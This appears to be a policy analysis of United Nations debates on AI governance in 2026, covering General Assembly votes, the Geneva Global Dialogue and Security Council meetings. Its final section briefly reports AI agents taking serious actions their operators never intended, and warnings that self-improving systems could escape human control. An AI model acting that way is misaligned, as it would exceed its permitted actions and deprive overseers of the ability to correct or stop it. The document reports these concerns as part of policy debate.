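Each September, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers address the Assembly in its general debate. In 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, only five delegations had raised it. Days before the 2026 session opened, Secretary-General Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

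The count measures attention, and it gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed proposal. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reviews statements from governments other than the West's AI powers and China, and finds that what leaders wanted varied widely.

President Erdoğan of Türkiye made the most ambitious proposal, calling a common legal framework "long overdue" and urging governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Such a treaty would be open to every state, including those the Council of Europe never invited to its talks. It would also have to satisfy far more governments with no interest in judicial independence or free elections, so it would probably contain less on democracy than the European treaty.

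Others objected to the premise that AI needs restraining. Nigeria's vice president, delivering his president's statement, said the country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Argentina, also under Milei, had been one of the original sponsors of the American resolution in 2024. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals, in effect a claim to digital sovereignty.

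States most often complained that they lacked access to AI and a say in its rules. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. South Africa and the DR Congo linked their claims to the minerals the industry needs, including cobalt. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all.

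Pakistan tried to combine the safety and access arguments. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow down frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix list this remark with those from the general debate, but Dar made it in the Security Council that week. His worry has some basis. If governments slow development when only a few companies have the strongest systems, those companies and their home countries keep their lead and are also best placed to say when it is safe to continue. Slowing down may still be right, but a proposal for it needs to address who gets access and when.

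### The vote on the Russian draft

Two months later the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions and includes all 193 members, took up a draft from Russia. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Moscow newspaper Коммерсантъ.

*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the fullest account of the draft resolution's contents. The sponsors wanted governments to review the first year of the scientific panel and the global dialogue, and to confirm their support for both. The draft affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the worldwide discussion of AI. It stresses technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity, the digital divide and strengthening digital sovereignty, a term that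 China's 2024 resolution did not contain. Like the 2024 texts, it leaves out military uses.

During the negotiations, other delegations accused Russia of setting up parallel talks, quoting selectively from the summary by the global dialogue's co-chairs, and giving too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages, but the draft still went to a vote.

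The committee approved the draft on 24 November, New York time, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives these figures in its summary of the UN's press release. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. The figure of 47 is more likely to be right because it comes from the UN and brings the total to 183 states, close to the 184 and 183 that voted on two other drafts in the same batch. The draft passed either way because abstentions do not count towards the result, but fewer than half of the states taking part supported it.

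Governments gave quite different reasons for opposing it:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance there.
- The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.
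- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

The American complaint probably refers to the passages on open-source AI. Resolution 78/311 had balanced such passages by also mentioning "other methods and business models". The US government itself promotes open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it was presumably objecting to a UN text favouring them over other approaches.

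The EU's point about process is the easier of its two points to follow. The process Ireland had in mind is probably the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which is due in 2027. Wording that the Assembly has already approved gives its sponsors an advantage when the next negotiation starts.

Western governments also have a precedent that gives them reason to worry about even a narrow Russian win. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 for a Russian resolution to start work on a cybercrime treaty, which the United States and the EU opposed. Many of the opponents then joined the talks so as not to leave the text to others, and five years later the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. The AI draft is much more modest, and Russia denied that it would duplicate any existing process.

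Supporters talked about development, with Cuba arguing that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar also voted in favour, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Mexico voted yes too, but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. The EU had a similar concern but voted the other way.

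Zambia's abstention is the hardest to explain as a split between rich and poor countries. Zambia had co-sponsored the American resolution in 2024 and, as UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* records, hosted a meeting with China on capacity-building. Although the 2026 text was full of support for developing countries, Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that those countries, especially the poorest, would need to take a meaningful part in the second global dialogue, due in New York in May 2027.

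The committee held recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts in that batch, and the United States now opposes many UN drafts on development, so a recorded vote was not unusual. But the opposition was larger this time. In November 2025 the same committee had passed its yearly resolution on digital technology by 174 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). When the Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). This time the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland were on the same side as the United States.

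### What the human rights sentence reveals

According to Kommersant, the Russian draft includes a sentence on the need to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout an AI system's life. The same sentence opens paragraph 5 of the American resolution of 2024, which many EU governments co-sponsored. A reader with only the texts and the voting record might wrongly conclude that the EU had turned against human rights in AI and that North Korea had begun to champion them.

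Neither is believable. The sentence is what diplomats call agreed language, wording that the Assembly has already accepted by consensus. A sponsor gives up nothing by copying it, and it makes the draft more awkward to oppose. Russia had lost the *Glukhin* case over face recognition three years before, and putting the sentence in a resolution did not oblige it to change anything. The Russian press accounts do not mention the second half of the paragraph, the call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. That call is the principle's only practical consequence, and the sponsors may have left it out.

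A vote against a text is an equally unreliable sign of what a government thinks of each part. No EU country voted against the scientific panel in February, but in November the EU opposed a draft whose stated purpose was to support the panel's work.

Chumakov attributed the Western votes to some states not wanting the text to give priority to helping developing countries, or to express concern that a few companies and governments control the technology. He may be partly right about the second point, since American companies would be the main target. The first is harder to reconcile with 2024, when the same governments accepted a whole resolution on capacity-building from China. They may simply not have wanted to give Russia a success at the UN during its war in Ukraine. None of them gave that as a reason, and the public record does not show how much it mattered.

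A better guide to a government's position is what it will fund or make concessions to get. Zambia asked about funding. Russia gave up passages to win votes but says it kept the emphasis on development. There is no record of any delegation offering or demanding anything over the human rights sentence, probably because nobody expected it to change what any government does.

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" has spread in a similar way. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly created an international day for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026). The proposal came from Tajikistan, which had sponsored the 2011 draft code on information security with Russia and China.

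The General Assembly has not yet adopted the Russian draft. The plenary, in which the same 193 states vote again, was due to consider it in December 2026. It usually considers the Second Committee's texts late in the month, and in 2023 it adopted two of the committee's technology texts on 19 December. Ten states did not vote in the committee, too few to overturn a margin of 22 unless other governments change their votes.

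## The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: human rights or access to technology

Russia's draft of November 2026 dealt with two UN bodies, a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel that reports to it. The General Assembly had created both by consensus in August 2025. At the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, some governments wanted to start from states' duties under human rights law, while others started from the fact that most countries cannot build, test or afford the most capable AI.

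### A forum and a panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, provides for a Dialogue of up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Costa Rica and Spain led the eight months of negotiations on the resolution. Every member state can attend the Dialogue, and so can companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Governments do not negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners.

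Human rights is one of seven topics in the Dialogue's mandate, along with safety, capacity gaps, the social and cultural effects of AI, compatibility between countries' rules, transparency and oversight, and open-source software. But the Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. A delegation that treats AI mainly as a development issue is therefore following the mandate, even if it also has other motives.

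The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in a yearly report that can inform policy but not prescribe it. No more than two of them may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

The panel and the Dialogue may not address military AI, and negotiators tightened this exclusion from draft to draft. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 text in which governments had promised to set up the two bodies. In the third draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, which would still have let experts look beyond it. The fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, limited the activities of both bodies to non-military AI, and this wording survived. The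 panel has since left out autonomous weapons and any malicious use of chemical or biological technology that concerns the military. As in the 2024 resolutions, the exclusion does not cover surveillance by a civilian agency.

The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, two of them American, after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. It would probably have done so without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle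 AI. Neither body can regulate anything, so the objection was in effect to the UN discussing AI at all.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Governments that voted for the panel also wanted different things from it. Britain asked the experts to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, while China wanted them to make capacity-building a "core issue".

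### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the meeting on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, their summary lists more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

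The co-chairs grouped the seven topics into four themes: the opportunities and social effects of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the sessions ran in pairs, with safety and human rights in the same three hours on the second morning, so a government that sent one AI specialist had to choose between them. In April the Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc, had thanked the co-chairs for trying to avoid overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small.

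The panel presented its findings on the first morning. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for firm evidence of harm may act too late.

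Both sides of the Geneva debate could cite the panel's findings. On access, the panel found that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and that the AI divide concerns the capacity to influence the technology as well as access to it. On rights, it found that AI has made it easier to monitor whole populations, and that people often cannot challenge an AI system's decisions because nobody can explain how the system reached them. The panel also identified more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but concluded that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

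The panel was less careful about elections. It wrote that deepfakes have heavily influenced some elections, although reviews of the 2024 campaigns found no evidence of a changed result. Later in the report, the panel acknowledged that experts disagree about such cases.

### What the written statements contain

Many delegations submitted their speeches in writing, so their contents can be compared. In an analysis for EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77, Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes capacity-building did not mention human rights. The scholars concluded that governments disagree about whether a rights-based approach is needed.

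In July the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent support for capacity-building, new voluntary funding, technology transfer, and a Dialogue that produces practical partnerships. It also wanted respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own policies. But the bloc described transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law as "essential". These cover much of what a rights-based approach requires in practice, though the bloc did not use that term.

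Two months earlier, at a preparatory meeting on safety and human rights on 13 May, the Group of 77 had spoken of the importance of respecting, protecting and promoting human rights in AI, and had ended by calling for AI that "respects human rights". On 8 May, it had expressed concern about the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and had argued that voluntary measures alone were not enough. The group may have left out human rights in July because the format was shorter, because the audience was ministers, or because one of its more than 130 members objected. Uruguay's delegation delivered all these statements for the group, and then spoke of human rights on its own behalf.

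Japan's silence is even weaker evidence of its views, because Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe and is subject to its human rights court.

The EU's statement, published in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), grounds AI policy in human rights law and gives special attention to children. Much of the rest describes Europe's supercomputers, investments and competitiveness. The EU offered to share its experience of regulation, but it did not mention capacity-building or promise poorer countries money. This omission does not mean the EU opposes capacity-building, which it has supported in several UN resolutions.

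At the session on AI divides, Chinese Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products without "being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). His definition stresses freedom to buy rather than domestic control, which suits a country that wants to export AI to states under American pressure not to buy it.

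The statements show each side's priorities. Each side named the principle that would burden it least. The EU already has rights legislation, and developing countries would receive the technology and money they were asking for.

### Surveillance or exclusion

The case for putting rights first is that providing access before safeguards gives officials more power over citizens, and they will have little reason to give it up later. Capacity-building programmes usually give computers, software and training to governments. Citizens benefit if the government uses these to run clinics, but a police force can use the same equipment and skills against the government's critics. Installing a surveillance system may take months, whereas courts and regulators need years to learn how to check one.

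Some harms may also be worst in the countries that most need access. According to the panel, AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The panel also cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The law also supports those who argue for putting rights first, because a state cannot use its level of development to excuse violations of civil and political rights.

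The case for putting access first begins with how unevenly countries share computing power and a say in the rules. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The panel cites a UN trade and development estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. If the countries that do take part required every developer to pass safety tests that only large companies have the staff and computers to run, the rule would look reasonable, but it would shut a start-up in Nairobi out of their markets. The Kenyan government would go on buying from abroad. The Group of 77 had this danger in mind in May, when it opposed standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement".

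The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could come to rely on foreign systems trained on their own national data. A supplier or its government can also cut off computing power in a political dispute, and the panel noted the "coercive power" this gives them.

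The argument for access to technology is most persuasive when it is about rights. If a regulator cannot inspect a system, it cannot find out whether the system discriminates, however good the country's equality law is. Most governments depend on models they cannot build, audit or fully adapt, so they need engineers, computers and access before they can enforce the safeguards that rights advocates want.

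The Group of 77's position is least persuasive about governments. The group wants companies and platforms to be accountable, but in July it did not ask for anything that would restrain a state that used its new technology to watch journalists. Respect for "policy space" could protect such a state from criticism.

### Where the two positions fit together

A health ministry might want to give nurses an AI assistant for patients who speak Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. A human rights lawyer would ask for an assessment before the tool reaches patients, a nurse with authority to overrule it, and a way to complain. A development official would ask for Tigrinya data, local engineers and enough computing power to adapt the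 model. The ministry would need all of these, and the engineers who adapt the tool could also do much of the assessment.

Existing law connects human rights with access to technology. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a companion to the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also obliges states to work towards its rights through international assistance and cooperation. In 2020 the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the right to benefit from science as requiring states to spread the benefits of new technologies while reducing their risks. Access to AI can therefore be a human rights claim in itself. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcribes a panel on existing governance initiatives from the second afternoon, at which one speaker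 proposed human rights law as the common framework for AI governance and named both treaties.

But the right belongs to people, not governments, so a patient can invoke it to ask for a better diagnosis, but an interior ministry can't invoke it to get cameras for tracking demonstrators. States also disagree about how far the right obliges rich countries to share technology, particularly technology owned by private companies. The two leading AI powers have each ratified only one of the framework's two treaties. China has ratified the treaty on economic and social rights, and the United States has ratified the one on civil and political rights.

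Some conflicts would remain even if every government accepted both treaties. When a ministry asks for help with face recognition in a country without independent courts to supervise its use, a donor has to refuse or accept the risk of misuse. Donors can avoid much of this problem by funding regulators, public testing and medical tools, but then outsiders decide which kinds of capacity a government should have.

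Civil society groups in developing countries have been more willing than governments to combine the two demands. CADE reports that the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, which together have 71 member organisations, sent the Dialogue a joint statement. They condemned the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies as neocolonial and called for AI led by the South and based on human rights. The disagreement in Geneva was therefore not simply between rich and poor countries.

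### The summary and its critics

The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
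- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

The list includes human rights even though the largest bloc did not mention them. However, it refers only to considering them, which is much weaker than the American-led resolution of 2024, in which governments agreed that human rights must be respected throughout a system's life. Children probably receive special mention because protecting them is uncontroversial. It mostly restrains companies and criminals, and seldom the participating governments.

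On 31 July, before the summary appeared, five civil society coalitions set out what they wanted from it. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the co-chairs to state that human rights law already applies to AI and to call for bans or moratoria on the worst uses, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and systems that enable lethal force. They also wanted impact assessments before use, remedies for victims, a cautious approach to unproven systems and recognition of AI's environmental harms.

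None of these demands appears in the four areas of convergence. Some had little chance, because lethal weapons are largely outside the Dialogue's mandate and governments that disagree about police cameras were unlikely to agree on a ban. The coalitions also overstate the 2024 resolution, which tells states to stop using unlawful systems but names none. The omission of the environment is harder to explain, because the Group of 77 had asked for it to be on the agenda in both April and May, as had campaigners.

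A further statement came through the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 governments. It is not purely a government position, because current and former members of the coalition's advisory network endorsed it, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. They wanted human rights to guide every part of AI governance instead of being one issue among many, and urged states not to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship. They also called for more capacity-building and scientific cooperation with developing countries. The Dialogue's programme was close to what they objected to, since it gave rights a separate session.

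These groups would judge the meeting by different results. The Group of 77 said success meant more developing countries gaining knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. Civil society wanted prohibitions and remedies, and complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a voice. In EEAS's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the EU had earlier asked for a mechanism to track whether governments kept their human rights commitments. By July it defined success as greater clarity and a willingness to keep talking, which the meeting was almost certain to achieve.

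### What a forum without power can do

Governments did not have to approve the summary, so no single state could remove human rights or the complaint about unequal access from it. The lack of approval also means that no state has to act on either subject. A consensus text would have had more authority, but the co-chairs might have had to drop one of the two subjects or might have failed to produce a document at all.

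The Dialogue did produce some practical help for countries. UN agencies launched new pages on their AI Resource Hub, an online directory, that list training, fellowships and technical assistance. UNESCO's representative said that only 87 of the initiatives in the directory involved more than one UN body, so a shared list may reduce duplication. The hub provides no money for more computers. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI for that purpose, but the Group of 77 complained in April that the draft programme did not mention it.

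Such a forum can also let governments hear objections before they negotiate a text. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* warned against two days of scripted national speeches and recommended treating the first two meetings as one process. Limiting speeches is difficult to combine with equality between states. The Group of 77 wanted more time for government speeches, so that every delegation could be heard, while civil society groups found too few chances to talk to governments directly.

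The next meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because resolution 79/325 requires them to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact later that year. Governments will then have to negotiate the wording, and a delegation that wants the text to include human rights or technology transfer will have to persuade those that left it out of their speeches.

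The panel will have more to offer by then, since the United Nations (2026) has announced that the panel's first full report will come out in 2027. Funding is less certain. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General is to support both bodies from existing resources, and voluntary donors are to pay for poorer delegations' travel. Guterres, who championed the panel and the fund, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will have to find donors while the United States, the UN's largest contributor, regards both bodies as an overreach. The Assembly may also decide at the 2027 review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

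## The UN Security Council: from military misuse to loss of control

Unlike the Geneva Dialogue, the UN Security Council can discuss military AI and oblige governments to act. It discussed AI at five high-level meetings between July 2023 and November 2026. At the first, speakers worried mainly about how states, terrorists and criminals might use the technology. In September 2026, the main subject was whether people could lose control of it. The Council has not adopted a resolution on either danger.

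### What the Council can order

The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, gives the Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one, and recommend how to settle it. If it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII, and member states must comply.

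The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the term covers whatever the Council agrees to treat as one. In 2014 the Council applied it to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, though it mostly asked governments to help. It had gone much further in 2004, when it adopted resolution 1540 and ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. Governments normally take on such duties by ratifying a treaty, but in this case the Council's 15 members imposed them on all states in a single vote.

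If the Council declared AI a threat to the peace, it could impose binding rules on all states in the same way. Describing AI as a danger to privacy, elections or development does not give any international body that power.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. The presidency rotates every month, and presidents usually arrange a debate on a subject they care about. A government can therefore get the Council to discuss AI fairly easily, but any permanent member can stop it from acting. In December 2021, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution on climate and security that 12 members had voted for.

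### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with enough standing claims that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can do things that ordinary politics would not allow. Securitisation fails without that acceptance, even if the danger is real.

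In the Council, the exceptional measure would be a binding order, and the most important audience is the five governments with a veto. The theory helps to separate whether a government accepts that AI is dangerous from whether it accepts that the danger gives the Council new authority, which the AI debates often treat as one question. Several governments have accepted that AI is dangerous but rejected new authority for the Council.

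Wæver himself was wary of securitisation. Emergencies cut debate short and strengthen the state, so he thought ordinary politics was usually a better way to deal with a problem.

### Three meetings about misuse

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also accused developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology. Secretary-General Guterres said that terrorists, criminals and governments might use AI to kill on a large scale, and he supported the idea of a new UN body for AI, modelled on organisations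 such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Two members objected to the setting. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all, and wanted experts to study it for several years in specialised forums. Brazil, then an elected member, took a position close to Wæver's advice. It warned against treating AI too much as a security issue and thought the General Assembly was a better place for a long-term discussion.

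The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, and the dangers discussed were much the same as at the first. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and wider inequality between countries, along with hopes that AI could help prevent conflicts and support peacekeepers. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, also spoke of repressive governments that use AI to track journalists and dissidents.

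Between formal meetings, members held informal Arria-formula meetings, which do not need the whole Council's agreement. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions one that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and another that Greece, France and South Korea organised on safe and inclusive AI in April 2025.

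South Korea, an elected member, convened the third formal meeting on 24 September 2025. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres put human control over the use of force first among his four priorities. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, described three risks: a few companies or countries gaining too much power, malicious use, and AI systems that do not follow human intentions. The third introduced a different kind of danger, because he said such systems could, at the extreme, permanently escape everyone's control. He asked the Council to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

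Another briefer, the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi, was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build all the leading models. She called for smaller systems that learn from less data and that more countries could afford to develop. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, feared that a technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the Iron Curtain.

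CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that governments already disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, thought the Council should meet the challenge of AI as it had once met that of nuclear weapons. China wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed weapons that kill without human intervention. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. The American government had brought the subject to the Council nine months earlier.

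### September 2026: the systems themselves become the threat

On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting devoted to safety risks from frontier AI. Two weeks earlier, the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), had told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that in several incidents over the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken serious actions their operators never intended.

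The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, and Bengio returned as a briefer. The other three briefers were the heads of AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. Barrot later wrote that he had decided to summon the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Council's rules only let it invite people who can supply information, and it cannot compel a company executive to appear.

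France gave two reasons why the subject belonged in the Council. The first, reported by the Center on International Cooperation, was that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. Barrot gives the second in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He argues that if models can act outside the limits their designers set, they are a real threat in themselves, and France judged this risk grave enough for the Council to take up.

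The argument about expertise fits easily into the Council's existing work. The Council has treated biological and chemical weapons in private hands as a threat to the peace since 2004, and a chatbot that helps someone make one is a new source of that threat. The argument about runaway models is newer, because there may be no hostile state or armed group to sanction. The Ebola resolution shows that the Council can recognise a threat that has no such actor behind it. But Ebola had already killed thousands of people by then, while the summer's incidents were breaches of computer security. France was asking the Council to act on what those incidents suggested about more capable systems.

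Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the main fear as humans losing control of AI systems that improve themselves. A system that does AI research can help build its successor, which can do the research faster, until the people responsible no longer have time to check each version before the next one arrives.

Bengio was far more certain than he had been the year before, and now called the dangers "real and imminent" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of exaggerating the risks to advertise their products, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying that they had chosen to race and could choose to slow down.

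The briefers' proposals overlapped. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman also asked for fast incident reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning governments about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to test frontier models and verify that others were complying.

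Little of this needs the Council's special powers. A technical agency or a group of willing governments could run an incident register, probably better than the Council could. The main exception is a worldwide ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, because the Council could make it binding on every state. The companies also have their own interest in common standards, which would protect the public but are easier for large firms to meet than for small ones.

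### Four different answers

Most of the governments whose positions are known accepted that frontier AI carries serious risks. They disagreed about who should deal with them.

Britain came closest to France's position. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that the companies were admitting they could not prevent disaster alone, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. He was therefore taking his main proposal from the Security Council to the G20, where no member has a veto but decisions are not legally binding.

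Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". His position was slightly softer than in his 2025 speech because he accepted international discussion, though he said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the theory's terms, he rejected the exceptional measure without denying the threat. He also said that US allies should share in the benefits of American technology.

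China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite view on governance. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad support. He accepted that AI poses risks of its own as well as risks from misuse, and asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He said people must always keep the final decision over military AI. He gave at least as much attention to access, saying that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also criticised exclusive groups that force others to take sides, much as Zhang had in 2023, and promoted an AI cooperation organisation that China has set up in Shanghai.

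Fu called for the UN to take the lead but did not say that the Council should. A framework negotiated by all UN members would give developing countries more influence, and China has many allies among them. It would also take much longer than a Council resolution.

Russia agreed that people must control AI, but its deputy ambassador said that each state should choose its own controls. Russia wanted any international dialogue to include everyone, work by consensus and take place between governments, according to another Xinhua report. Limiting the dialogue to governments would reduce the role of the company heads who had just spoken. According to РАПСИ, the Russian mission also objected to the Council as a forum, warning that Western countries dominate it and might use it to impose rules that preserve their lead in AI, at the expense of more inclusive bodies.

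Russia and the United States thus both wanted national control, the United States to protect its companies from foreign regulators and Russia to prevent a body in which the West is strong from regulating AI. Two months later, Russia asked the General Assembly to affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI.
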